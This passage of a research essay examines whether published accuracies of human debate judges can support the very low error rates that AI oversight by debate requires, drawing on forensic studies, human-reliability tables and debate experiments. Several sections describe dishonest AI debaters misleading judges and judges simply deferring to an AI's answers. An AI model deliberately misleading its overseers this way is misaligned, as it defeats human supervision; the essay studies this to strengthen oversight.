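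*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) reports the error rates from the 2011 fingerprint study under several scoring rules. The table gives the rates under three of these rules, along with the corresponding rates for bullets, calculated from Monson and colleagues' counts.

| Comparisons | Inconclusives correct | Inconclusives left out | Inconclusives wrong |
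|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, nonmatching | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Fingerprints, matching | 7.5% | 14.2% | 55% |
| Bullets, nonmatching | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Bullets, matching | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23% |

Monson and colleagues argue that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about the source, so the answer can't be false. Bullets often carry too few marks to determine the source, and an examiner who admits this avoids a wrong identification. Counting such answers as false positives would also mix a dangerous mistake with an honest admission of uncertainty.

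Critics reply that the items in these studies have true answers and that some examiners find them. An examiner who answered "inconclusive" to every difficult item could have an error rate of zero without showing any skill. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, cite court testimony that a major testing service counted inconclusive answers as errors until about 1998, and stopped partly because error rates in firearms tests were high.

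Luby and Kadane propose a compromise. Suppose a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. If two of eight examiners give only inconclusive answers and the others give none, the cause lies with those two examiners. If all eight find the same one of four items inconclusive, the cause lies with the item. The researchers therefore measure how much the share of inconclusive answers varies between examiners and how much it varies between items, then attribute to the examiners

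variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between items).

The method attributes 15.5% of inconclusive answers on nonmatching fingerprints to the examiners rather than the prints. For nonmatching bullets, the share is 74% among examiners who were willing to exclude a bullet on its fine markings. If those shares of the inconclusive answers counted as errors, the error rates would be roughly 3% for fingerprints and 43% for bullets. The method can't detect a failing that all examiners share, because when everyone finds an item inconclusive, it attributes their answers to the item.

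Leaving inconclusive answers out of the calculation can produce absurd error rates. Some laboratories don't let examiners exclude a bullet based on its fine markings, and this policy applied to 7% of the participants in Monson and colleagues' study. Luby and Kadane grouped the examiners who never made such exclusions. The group's false positive rate was 100%, because its only definite answers about nonmatching bullets were wrong identifications. The rate was 0.4% when inconclusive answers were scored as correct.

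Some researchers have suggested scoring inconclusive answers against the consensus of other examiners. Monson and colleagues point out that the consensus can be wrong, citing a study of palm prints. In 45 cases, one examiner declared a match where the consensus was exclusion, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of them. An answer key for debate questions could fail in the same way if it came from a vote among people who resemble the judges.

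The consequences of an inconclusive forensic report depend on the rest of the case, so forensic scientists can't settle the dispute by scoring each answer according to its effect under the rules, as researchers can in a debate test.

### Volunteers and missing answers

Khan and Carriquiry raise two objections that apply however the answers are scored. First, as far as they know, every black-box study has relied on volunteers, who may be better examiners than those who did not take part. They collected the CVs of 60 firearms experts who had been involved in court cases. Only 38% both belonged to the main professional association and worked for a public employer, which Khan and Carriquiry understood to be two of the conditions for joining the firearms study.

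The published accounts of those conditions conflict. Monson and colleagues write that membership wasn't required, and 18 of the 157 participants who answered a question about accreditation worked in unaccredited laboratories. They accept that their convenience sample wasn't random. They also suggest that, because the items were unusually difficult, the measured rates may be an upper bound on error rates in real cases. But using difficult items doesn't correct for the bias from sampling unusually careful people.

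Khan and Carriquiry also object that many answers are missing. In several studies, about a third of the people who enrolled never answered any items. Those who started often stopped early, and Khan and Carriquiry estimate that about 35% of the bullet comparisons across all stages of the firearms study are missing. If examiners would have wrongly matched 5% of the nonmatching bullets they skipped, the true rate would be about 2.2% instead of 0.7%.

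*Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* summarises a palm print study in which 226 examiners made 12,279 decisions, with 0.7% false positives and 9.5% false negatives. Examiners employed outside the United States made half of the false positives but were only 18% of the participants. They were also 29% of those who skipped more than half of their items, but only 19% of all examiners whose background was known.

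A difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern, but two other groups with higher error rates did not. Khan and Carriquiry also note that examiners rated 910 of their completed items "very easy" and 545 "very difficult". This is weak evidence of skipping, because the study may have included fewer difficult items.

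Researchers running these studies usually attribute missing responses to examiners' workload. Monson and colleagues report that some volunteers withdrew before seeing any items, so difficult items can't have been the reason. Khan and Carriquiry answer that being busy can also introduce bias, since a busy examiner may do the easy comparisons and skip the slow ones. Experimenters could settle this by publishing which items each person skipped, but the palm print researchers declined to release that information.

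### Tables of human error in nuclear power and aviation

Safety engineers often need the probability of an error that hardly anyone has observed, such as an operator skipping a step during a reactor emergency. *Human reliability analysis* provides these probabilities in tables. The best-known method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), comes from a handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator in 1983. An analyst divides a task into steps, looks up an error probability for each, and adjusts it for stress and dependence between steps. Data were scarce, so many of the tabulated values are based on Swain and Guttmann's own judgment.

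Williams developed HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) in the 1980s, drawing on published experiments. The analyst chooses one of a few general types of task and multiplies its error probability by factors for bad conditions. HEART assigns an error probability of 0.04% to a familiar, highly practised task done by a motivated expert who has time to correct mistakes. Severe time pressure can multiply this by up to 11. If the analyst judges that half of this effect applies, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6, and the estimate becomes 0.24%. Engineers have since adapted HEART for air traffic control.

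In the 1990s, Kirwan and colleagues tested THERP, HEART and a related method by asking 30 practitioners to estimate error probabilities that were already known from data. About seven in ten estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true value. That level of accuracy is useful for finding the weakest step in a procedure. But a judge with an estimated error rate of 0.04% could easily have a true rate of 0.4%, so these methods can at most help experimenters choose the size of a test. They also cover accidental errors, not errors that an opponent is looking for.

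### Missing what rarely occurs

People miss a target more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, and Wolfe and colleagues first studied it in laboratory experiments on visual search. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one image in ten contains one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

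An experiment in *How did I miss that?* shows the effect within a single search task. Observers looked for specific objects and for any member of certain categories. When both target types were equally common, observers missed 9% of the specific objects and 23% of the category members. When category members made up a fifth of the targets, observers missed 5% of the specific objects and 37.5% of the category members.

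Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes two common explanations: observers demand stronger evidence before reporting a rare target, and they stop searching too soon. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame lapses of attention, based on a study in which 60 people searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials.

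The frequency of planted errors in a debate test is therefore part of the judges' working conditions. Suppose judges miss 5% of false claims when half of all claims are false, but 30% when only one in a hundred is, as in real use. A test in which half the claims are false would then understate the real miss rate by a factor of six.

The overall error rate can hide this rise in missed lies. If judges never reject a true claim, they are wrong on 2.5% of all judgments in the test but only 0.3% in real use, so they seem to improve. But a debater deciding whether to lie cares about the 30% chance that the judge will accept the lie. As training makes lies rarer, judges may become easier to fool, which would make lying worthwhile again.

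It's uncertain how strongly this applies to debate. A radiologist has to search a whole image, whereas a debate judge has an opponent who points to the suspected error. The judge could still grow careless if nearly all such accusations turn out to be false. Fingerprint examiners showed no clear sign of the effect. Matching pairs fell from 68% of the items in the 2011 study to 20% in the newer one, yet wrong exclusions fell from 5.3% to 4.2% of the responses to matching pairs. But the studies used different examiners and prints, so this isn't a clean comparison.

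The frequency of matching pairs also affects how far anyone can trust a verdict, even if judges' error rates stay the same. In the 2011 study, 59% of the comparisons involved matching pairs, and 99.8% of the identifications were correct. If only 1% of the pairs had matched, about one identification in five would have been wrong, because the nonmatching pairs, which produce false positives, would have far outnumbered the matching ones.

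Experimenters can measure misses at the natural frequency of false claims, which takes many judgments of true claims, or change the frequency in real use to match the test. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only one increased the detection of rare targets. They inserted short bursts in which targets were common and observers were told whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms.

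A debate system could do something similar by permanently mixing planted errors into the judges' work. If 1% of real claims are false, raising the share to 10% takes ten planted errors for every 100 real claims. Raising it to 50% takes 98, which nearly doubles the work. Judges might also learn to recognise the planted errors, so experimenters would still need to check how often judges catch real ones.

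### The lowest credible rates and the recurring faults

The lowest error rates that these studies have measured credibly are between 0.1% and 0.2%, for false positives by fingerprint examiners. Monson and colleagues cite a study of bullets with a false positive rate of 0.08%, but the upper confidence limit is 0.4%. They also list a study with no errors, but it had only 344 comparisons, so the upper bound is about 0.9% at best. None of these results is enough to show that even the false positive rate is at most 0.1%, and the fingerprint examiners' false negatives were at least 20 times as common as their false positives.

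The same design faults recur across studies. Researchers test volunteers who know they are being tested, and ignore the items those volunteers leave unanswered. They score inconclusive answers in whichever way gives the lowest error rate, and they choose a mix of matching and nonmatching items that may differ greatly from the mix in real work.

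## What published judge accuracies can and cannot show

In two debate experiments from 2023 and 2024, human judges picked the wrong side in 16% and 12% of debates, roughly a hundred times as often as fingerprint examiners make false positives. A guarantee that depends on errors being rare can't rest on such rates. But the judges had a different task from deciding a leaf question, so the results don't show that people would also do badly at that.

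### The experiments

In most of this work, two debaters who have read a science fiction story argue for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hasn't read the story decides between them. The debaters can quote from the story, and software confirms that the quotes are genuine. The questions come from QuALITY, a dataset for testing reading comprehension of long texts.

Parrish and colleagues ran the first versions in 2022 and found that one or two turns of argument didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suggest that the judges may have paid little attention to the debaters because they could skim the story themselves for 90 seconds, and that the debaters hardly had to defend their claims.

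In their own experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the story completely and let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop. The 19 participants, mostly members of a university debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 74% of 96 *consultancies*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and in 84% of 154 debates. In another 87 debates, GPT-4 argued both sides and the human judges were right 78% of the time.

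In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used only AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. The researchers recruited 30 judges, kept 21 after a trial period, and collected 953 judgments on 47 questions. The judges were wrong 161 times, in 12% of the judgments on debates and 22% of those on consultancies. The percentages in the paper's error analysis are consistent with about 57 wrong judgments in about 480 debates.

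Two publications from 2026 cover other subjects. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four difficult questions with an AI system's help. The half who also saw a one-turn debate, in which the AI argued for both answers, were right 73% of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that human judges were right 57.6% of the time after a debate. The questions and the form of debate also changed, so the lower accuracies don't mean that judges have become worse.

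The table gives the upper confidence bound for each result and the bound for the same number of judgments with no errors. Both bounds assume that all judgments are independent. Several counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Experiment | Judges | Questions | Judgments | Wrong | Upper bound | Bound with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 | about 107 | 154 | 24 (16%) | 21% | 1.9% |
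| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | up to 19 | about 75 | 87 | 19 (22%) | 30% | 3.4% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 21 | 47 | about 480 | about 57 (12%) | 15% | 0.6% |
| Recchia and colleagues, one-turn debates | about 96 | up to 192 | about 384 | about 104 (27%) | 31% | 0.8% |

### Error rates far above the targets

The lowest upper bound in the table, 15%, is above even the loosest limit for doubly-efficient debate, 10%. The judges' error rate in the 2024 experiment was about 500 times the 0.024% limit for prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and *d* = 5.

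Keeping only the most confident verdicts doesn't produce very small error rates. Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts with less than 75% confidence in debates where judges only read the transcript. They kept 65% of the verdicts, and 6% of those were wrong. In the 2023 experiment with human debaters, judges who stated at least 95% confidence were wrong 12% of the time.

Khan and colleagues raised accuracy on debates from 88% to between 95% and 98% by combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence. But the 47 questions gave only 47 panel decisions. An accuracy of 98% corresponds to about one wrong answer, and one error in 47 gives an upper bound of nearly 10% on the error rate.

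### Too few judgments even for a perfect score

Even if all the judges had been right every time, none of the experiments could have shown that the error rate was 0.1% or lower. The largest could have shown that it was at most 0.6%, which is low enough for some of the looser targets but not for long or fragile arguments.

Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments, including those from pilot experiments and consultancies, and report more than a thousand hours of judging. Even if all the judgments had been correct, independent judgments of debates, the bound would have been about 0.05%, twice the 0.024% target.

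The judgments weren't independent either. In the final experiment, 21 people judged the same 47 questions. With no errors, the cautious reading is that up to 6% of similar questions could mislead everyone and up to 13% of similar judges could be error-prone. The 2026 experiment with 507 judges used only 10 topics. Even if all 507 had been right about every topic, up to 26% of similar topics could mislead nearly everyone.

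The answer key also contains too many doubtful answers to support a strict target on its own. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was correct. The debaters rated it ambiguous 10% of the time and probably or definitely wrong 3% of the time. The researchers estimate from this that a judge could score at most about 92.5%, though they note that the true ceiling may be higher because debaters could sometimes guess the intended answer.

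Khan and colleagues selected their questions more strictly, keeping only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. They also checked each one by hand. This probably made the answer key more accurate, but it also removed the questions whose answers are hardest to establish.

### A verdict on a whole debate

These experiments measure how often a judge picks the wrong side after reading an entire argument. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the transcript could be up to 900 words. Khan and colleagues point out that the original 2018 proposal is stricter, because the judge has to check only one component of the argument.

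The judge also can't look anything up. With human debaters, the quotes in an average debate covered only 3.5% of the story. In the software library example, the judge could check which version was running. The closest equivalent in the reading task is checking whether a quote appears in the story, which software already does.

A judge can therefore reach the wrong verdict without misjudging any small question. If the honest debater never quotes the line that settles the matter, the judge may reason correctly from the available quotes and still choose the wrong answer. Both research teams read the debates that judges had got wrong and recorded the causes, allowing more than one per debate.

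| Cause, as a share of wrong verdicts on debates | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Honest debater didn't respond properly to the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | not possible |
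| Judge chose the wrong answer by accident | not recorded | 4% |
| Faulty question or official answer | 13% | not recorded |

The most common cause in both experiments was a failure by the honest debater. Such failures affect whether debate works, but they aren't part of the judge's error rate on leaf questions. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano found a related problem in debates about physics puzzles. A dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small steps. Both debaters knew the argument was wrong, but neither could say with confidence which step was mistaken, so an accurate judge wouldn't have helped.

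Other mistakes could occur just as easily on a leaf question. Khan and colleagues attribute 4% of the wrong verdicts on debates and 3% of those on consultancies to accidents, in which the judge's written explanation supported the other answer. That is about five accidents in 953 judgments, or 0.5%. If accidents were independent and their true rate were below 0.2%, five or more would occur less than 5% of the time. With that interface, accidents alone would probably push the error rate above 0.1%, however simple the question. Asking judges to confirm their choice might prevent most accidents, but experimenters would have to test this.

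There is no general way to convert a whole-debate error rate into one for leaf questions. If each verdict depended on 12 leaf questions and judges got each one wrong 1% of the time, they would make at least one mistake in about 11% of debates. If the honest debaters caused every wrong verdict, the judges' error rate on leaf questions could be zero. If trained debaters chose the leaf questions that people most often misunderstand, the error rate on those could be higher than 12%.

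### Different debaters, judges and questions

The debaters in these experiments hadn't trained against the judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' 2024 study with AI judges, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, notes that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training has converged. Picking the best of 16 arguments puts some pressure on the judge, but far less than a long training run that rewards every successful trick.

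Judge accuracy depends heavily on the skill of the dishonest side. In consultancies, human experts who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, and judges were less accurate when it argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest debaters may have better strategies than the ones their participants found.

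Training for honesty can also make an AI system a poor dishonest debater. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers reduced these concessions by choosing wrong answers that the story made plausible. They warn that if the dishonest debater always gave up, judges would be 100% accurate and the experiment would be useless.

Stronger debaters don't necessarily make judges less accurate, though. When the same researchers replaced GPT-4-Turbo with two less persuasive models, human judges identified the right answer less often. Greater skill may help the debater arguing for the right answer more than it helps the opponent. The experiments covered only a limited range of skill, so they don't show whether this holds when debaters are trained directly on what a judge will accept.

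The 21 judges in the 2024 experiment were also unusual. They had practised for weeks, and the researchers had selected them for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another. This method avoids selecting judges by their score, but it could favour people who share the same misunderstandings. In the 2023 experiment, the two best judges made no errors in 36 debates. Even if they had been chosen in advance, 36 correct judgments would show only that their error rate was probably below 8%.

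That experiment does provide a rare estimate of how much debate judges differ. In the statistical model that Michael and colleagues fitted, the variance in judges' log-odds of being right is about 0.2, which corresponds to an ICC for judges of roughly 0.025. At that ICC, 300 judgments from one person would provide about as much information as 35 independent ones. The estimate comes from only 19 people with an error rate of 16%, so the ICC for rare errors could be quite different.

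Finally, the questions came from a reading test. The researchers chose questions that most people answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story, and gave each debate one right and one wrong answer. Neither the difficulty nor the share of false claims matches what a system would produce in training.

A developer therefore can't cite an accuracy of 88% as evidence that its judges meet an error-rate target of 0.1%, or even 5%. Nor can a critic cite the 12% error rate as evidence that software engineers would misread a version number more than once in a thousand tries, because that would require testing the engineers on that kind of question.

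### What the comparisons support

The experiments were mainly meant to compare ways of supervising AI, and they are much better suited to that than to estimating very small error rates. About 220 judgments in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 78% to 88%. Errors in the answer key also matter less in a comparison, because they lower the measured accuracy of both groups.

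Both research teams found that judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The difference was barely significant with human debaters (p = 0.04), but clearer when judges read finished transcripts of AI debates (p = 0.001). In Khan and colleagues' earlier rounds, judges of finished debates were right 86% to 92% of the time, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in every round that compared them. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

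This advantage depends on who is arguing. When GPT-4 was the expert in the 2023 experiment, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Kenton and colleagues also consider consultancy a weak baseline, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In practice, an AI system would usually give the answer it considers correct, which the researchers call *open consultancy*. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which a supervision method gave human judges an advantage over open consultancy with a leading AI model.

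### Judges who rely on the AI system

A judge who always agrees with an AI system can be highly accurate without detecting any of its errors. If the system is right 99.9% of the time, the judge's error rate is 0.1%, which would appear to meet a strict target.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that something like this contributed to an influential 2022 result. Bowman and colleagues had reported that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The participants seemed to be spotting the model's mistakes by cross-examining it. In the new analysis of 399 answers to general knowledge questions, participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when they sent no messages at all.

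That pattern is consistent with people relying on their own knowledge when they can and otherwise accepting the model's answer. It could also arise because difficult questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The reanalysis therefore weakens the original explanation without proving the new one. On questions about long stories, where participants had little knowledge of their own, conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy.

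In the preliminary experiment, the AI system's answers were right 75% of the time. People who only questioned the system did no better than someone who accepted every answer, and neither did people who also saw a one-turn debate.

The main experiment gave 106 people more time and better conditions. They answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online after seeing the AI system's answer. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, again close to the system's 75%.

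Participants' research was somewhat informative, since their confidence rose less in the system's wrong answers than in its right ones. But many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. The AI-written guidance was also often unhelpful. For the questions the system got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

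A full debate might prevent this by having an opponent supply the contradicting evidence. Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several turns, and they say their results may not apply to stronger methods or to questions that are easier to check.

### Why AI judges can't stand in for people

AI judges are cheap enough for much larger experiments. Kenton and colleagues used language models in place of human judges on nine tasks with 128 questions each, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. It also led to more accurate verdicts than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but made little or no consistent difference on the other tasks. The researchers suggest human studies as a next step.

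Even a perfect score on all 1,152 questions would give an upper bound of about 0.26% on the error rate, and that bound would apply only to the models. Human and AI judges differ in how often they fail and in the kinds of mistakes they make. On the reading task, Khan and colleagues' human judges were right in 88% of debates and their best AI judge in 76%. The AI judges preferred longer arguments, sometimes trusted quotes that the software had failed to verify, and could change their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. They were also overconfident, while the human judges were underconfident.

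Taking three votes from the same AI judge reduced its errors by 19%, and further votes didn't help. Weighted votes by several people reduced errors by more than half. The voting rules and question sets differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that one model's votes share more errors than different people's votes do.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found in 2026 experiments that debate can help people but fail to help AI judges. The judge that grew less reliable in the mathematics experiment described earlier was also an AI model, so its error rate doesn't show how quickly a system could learn to mislead people.

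Researchers can still use AI judges to find promising debate rules or types of question that might cause trouble. But as with the simulated judges discussed earlier, using an AI judge's error rate in place of a human one would not reduce the number of human judgments needed.

### Checking a new accuracy claim

Someone reading a new claim about the accuracy of debate judges can check the following:

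- Find the target. It should come from a named guarantee with stated parameters, and the claim should specify whether the limit applies to an average or to every question.
- Find the number of judgments and errors, and calculate the upper bound. With *n* judgments, the bound can't be lower than about 3/*n*.
- Count the judges and the questions as well as the judgments, and check whether the bound allows for clustering.
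- Read an example of what the judge had to decide. Check whether it was a leaf question or a whole debate, and whether the judge could look up the disputed fact.
- Check whether the questions came from debaters trained to win, and whether those debaters have changed since the test.
- Compare the error rate of the answer key with the claimed error rate of the judges. If the key is wrong more often, the claim needs other support.
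- Look for missing judges, questions and answers. Recalculate the error rate with abstentions and low-confidence verdicts counted as errors.
- Find out how many of the claims were false and how many of those the judges caught. Compare the judges' accuracy with that of someone who always accepts the AI system's answer.
- Check whether the judges were people. If they were AI models, look for a direct comparison with human judges on the same questions.
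- If the claim is about an improvement, check what the researchers compared it with.
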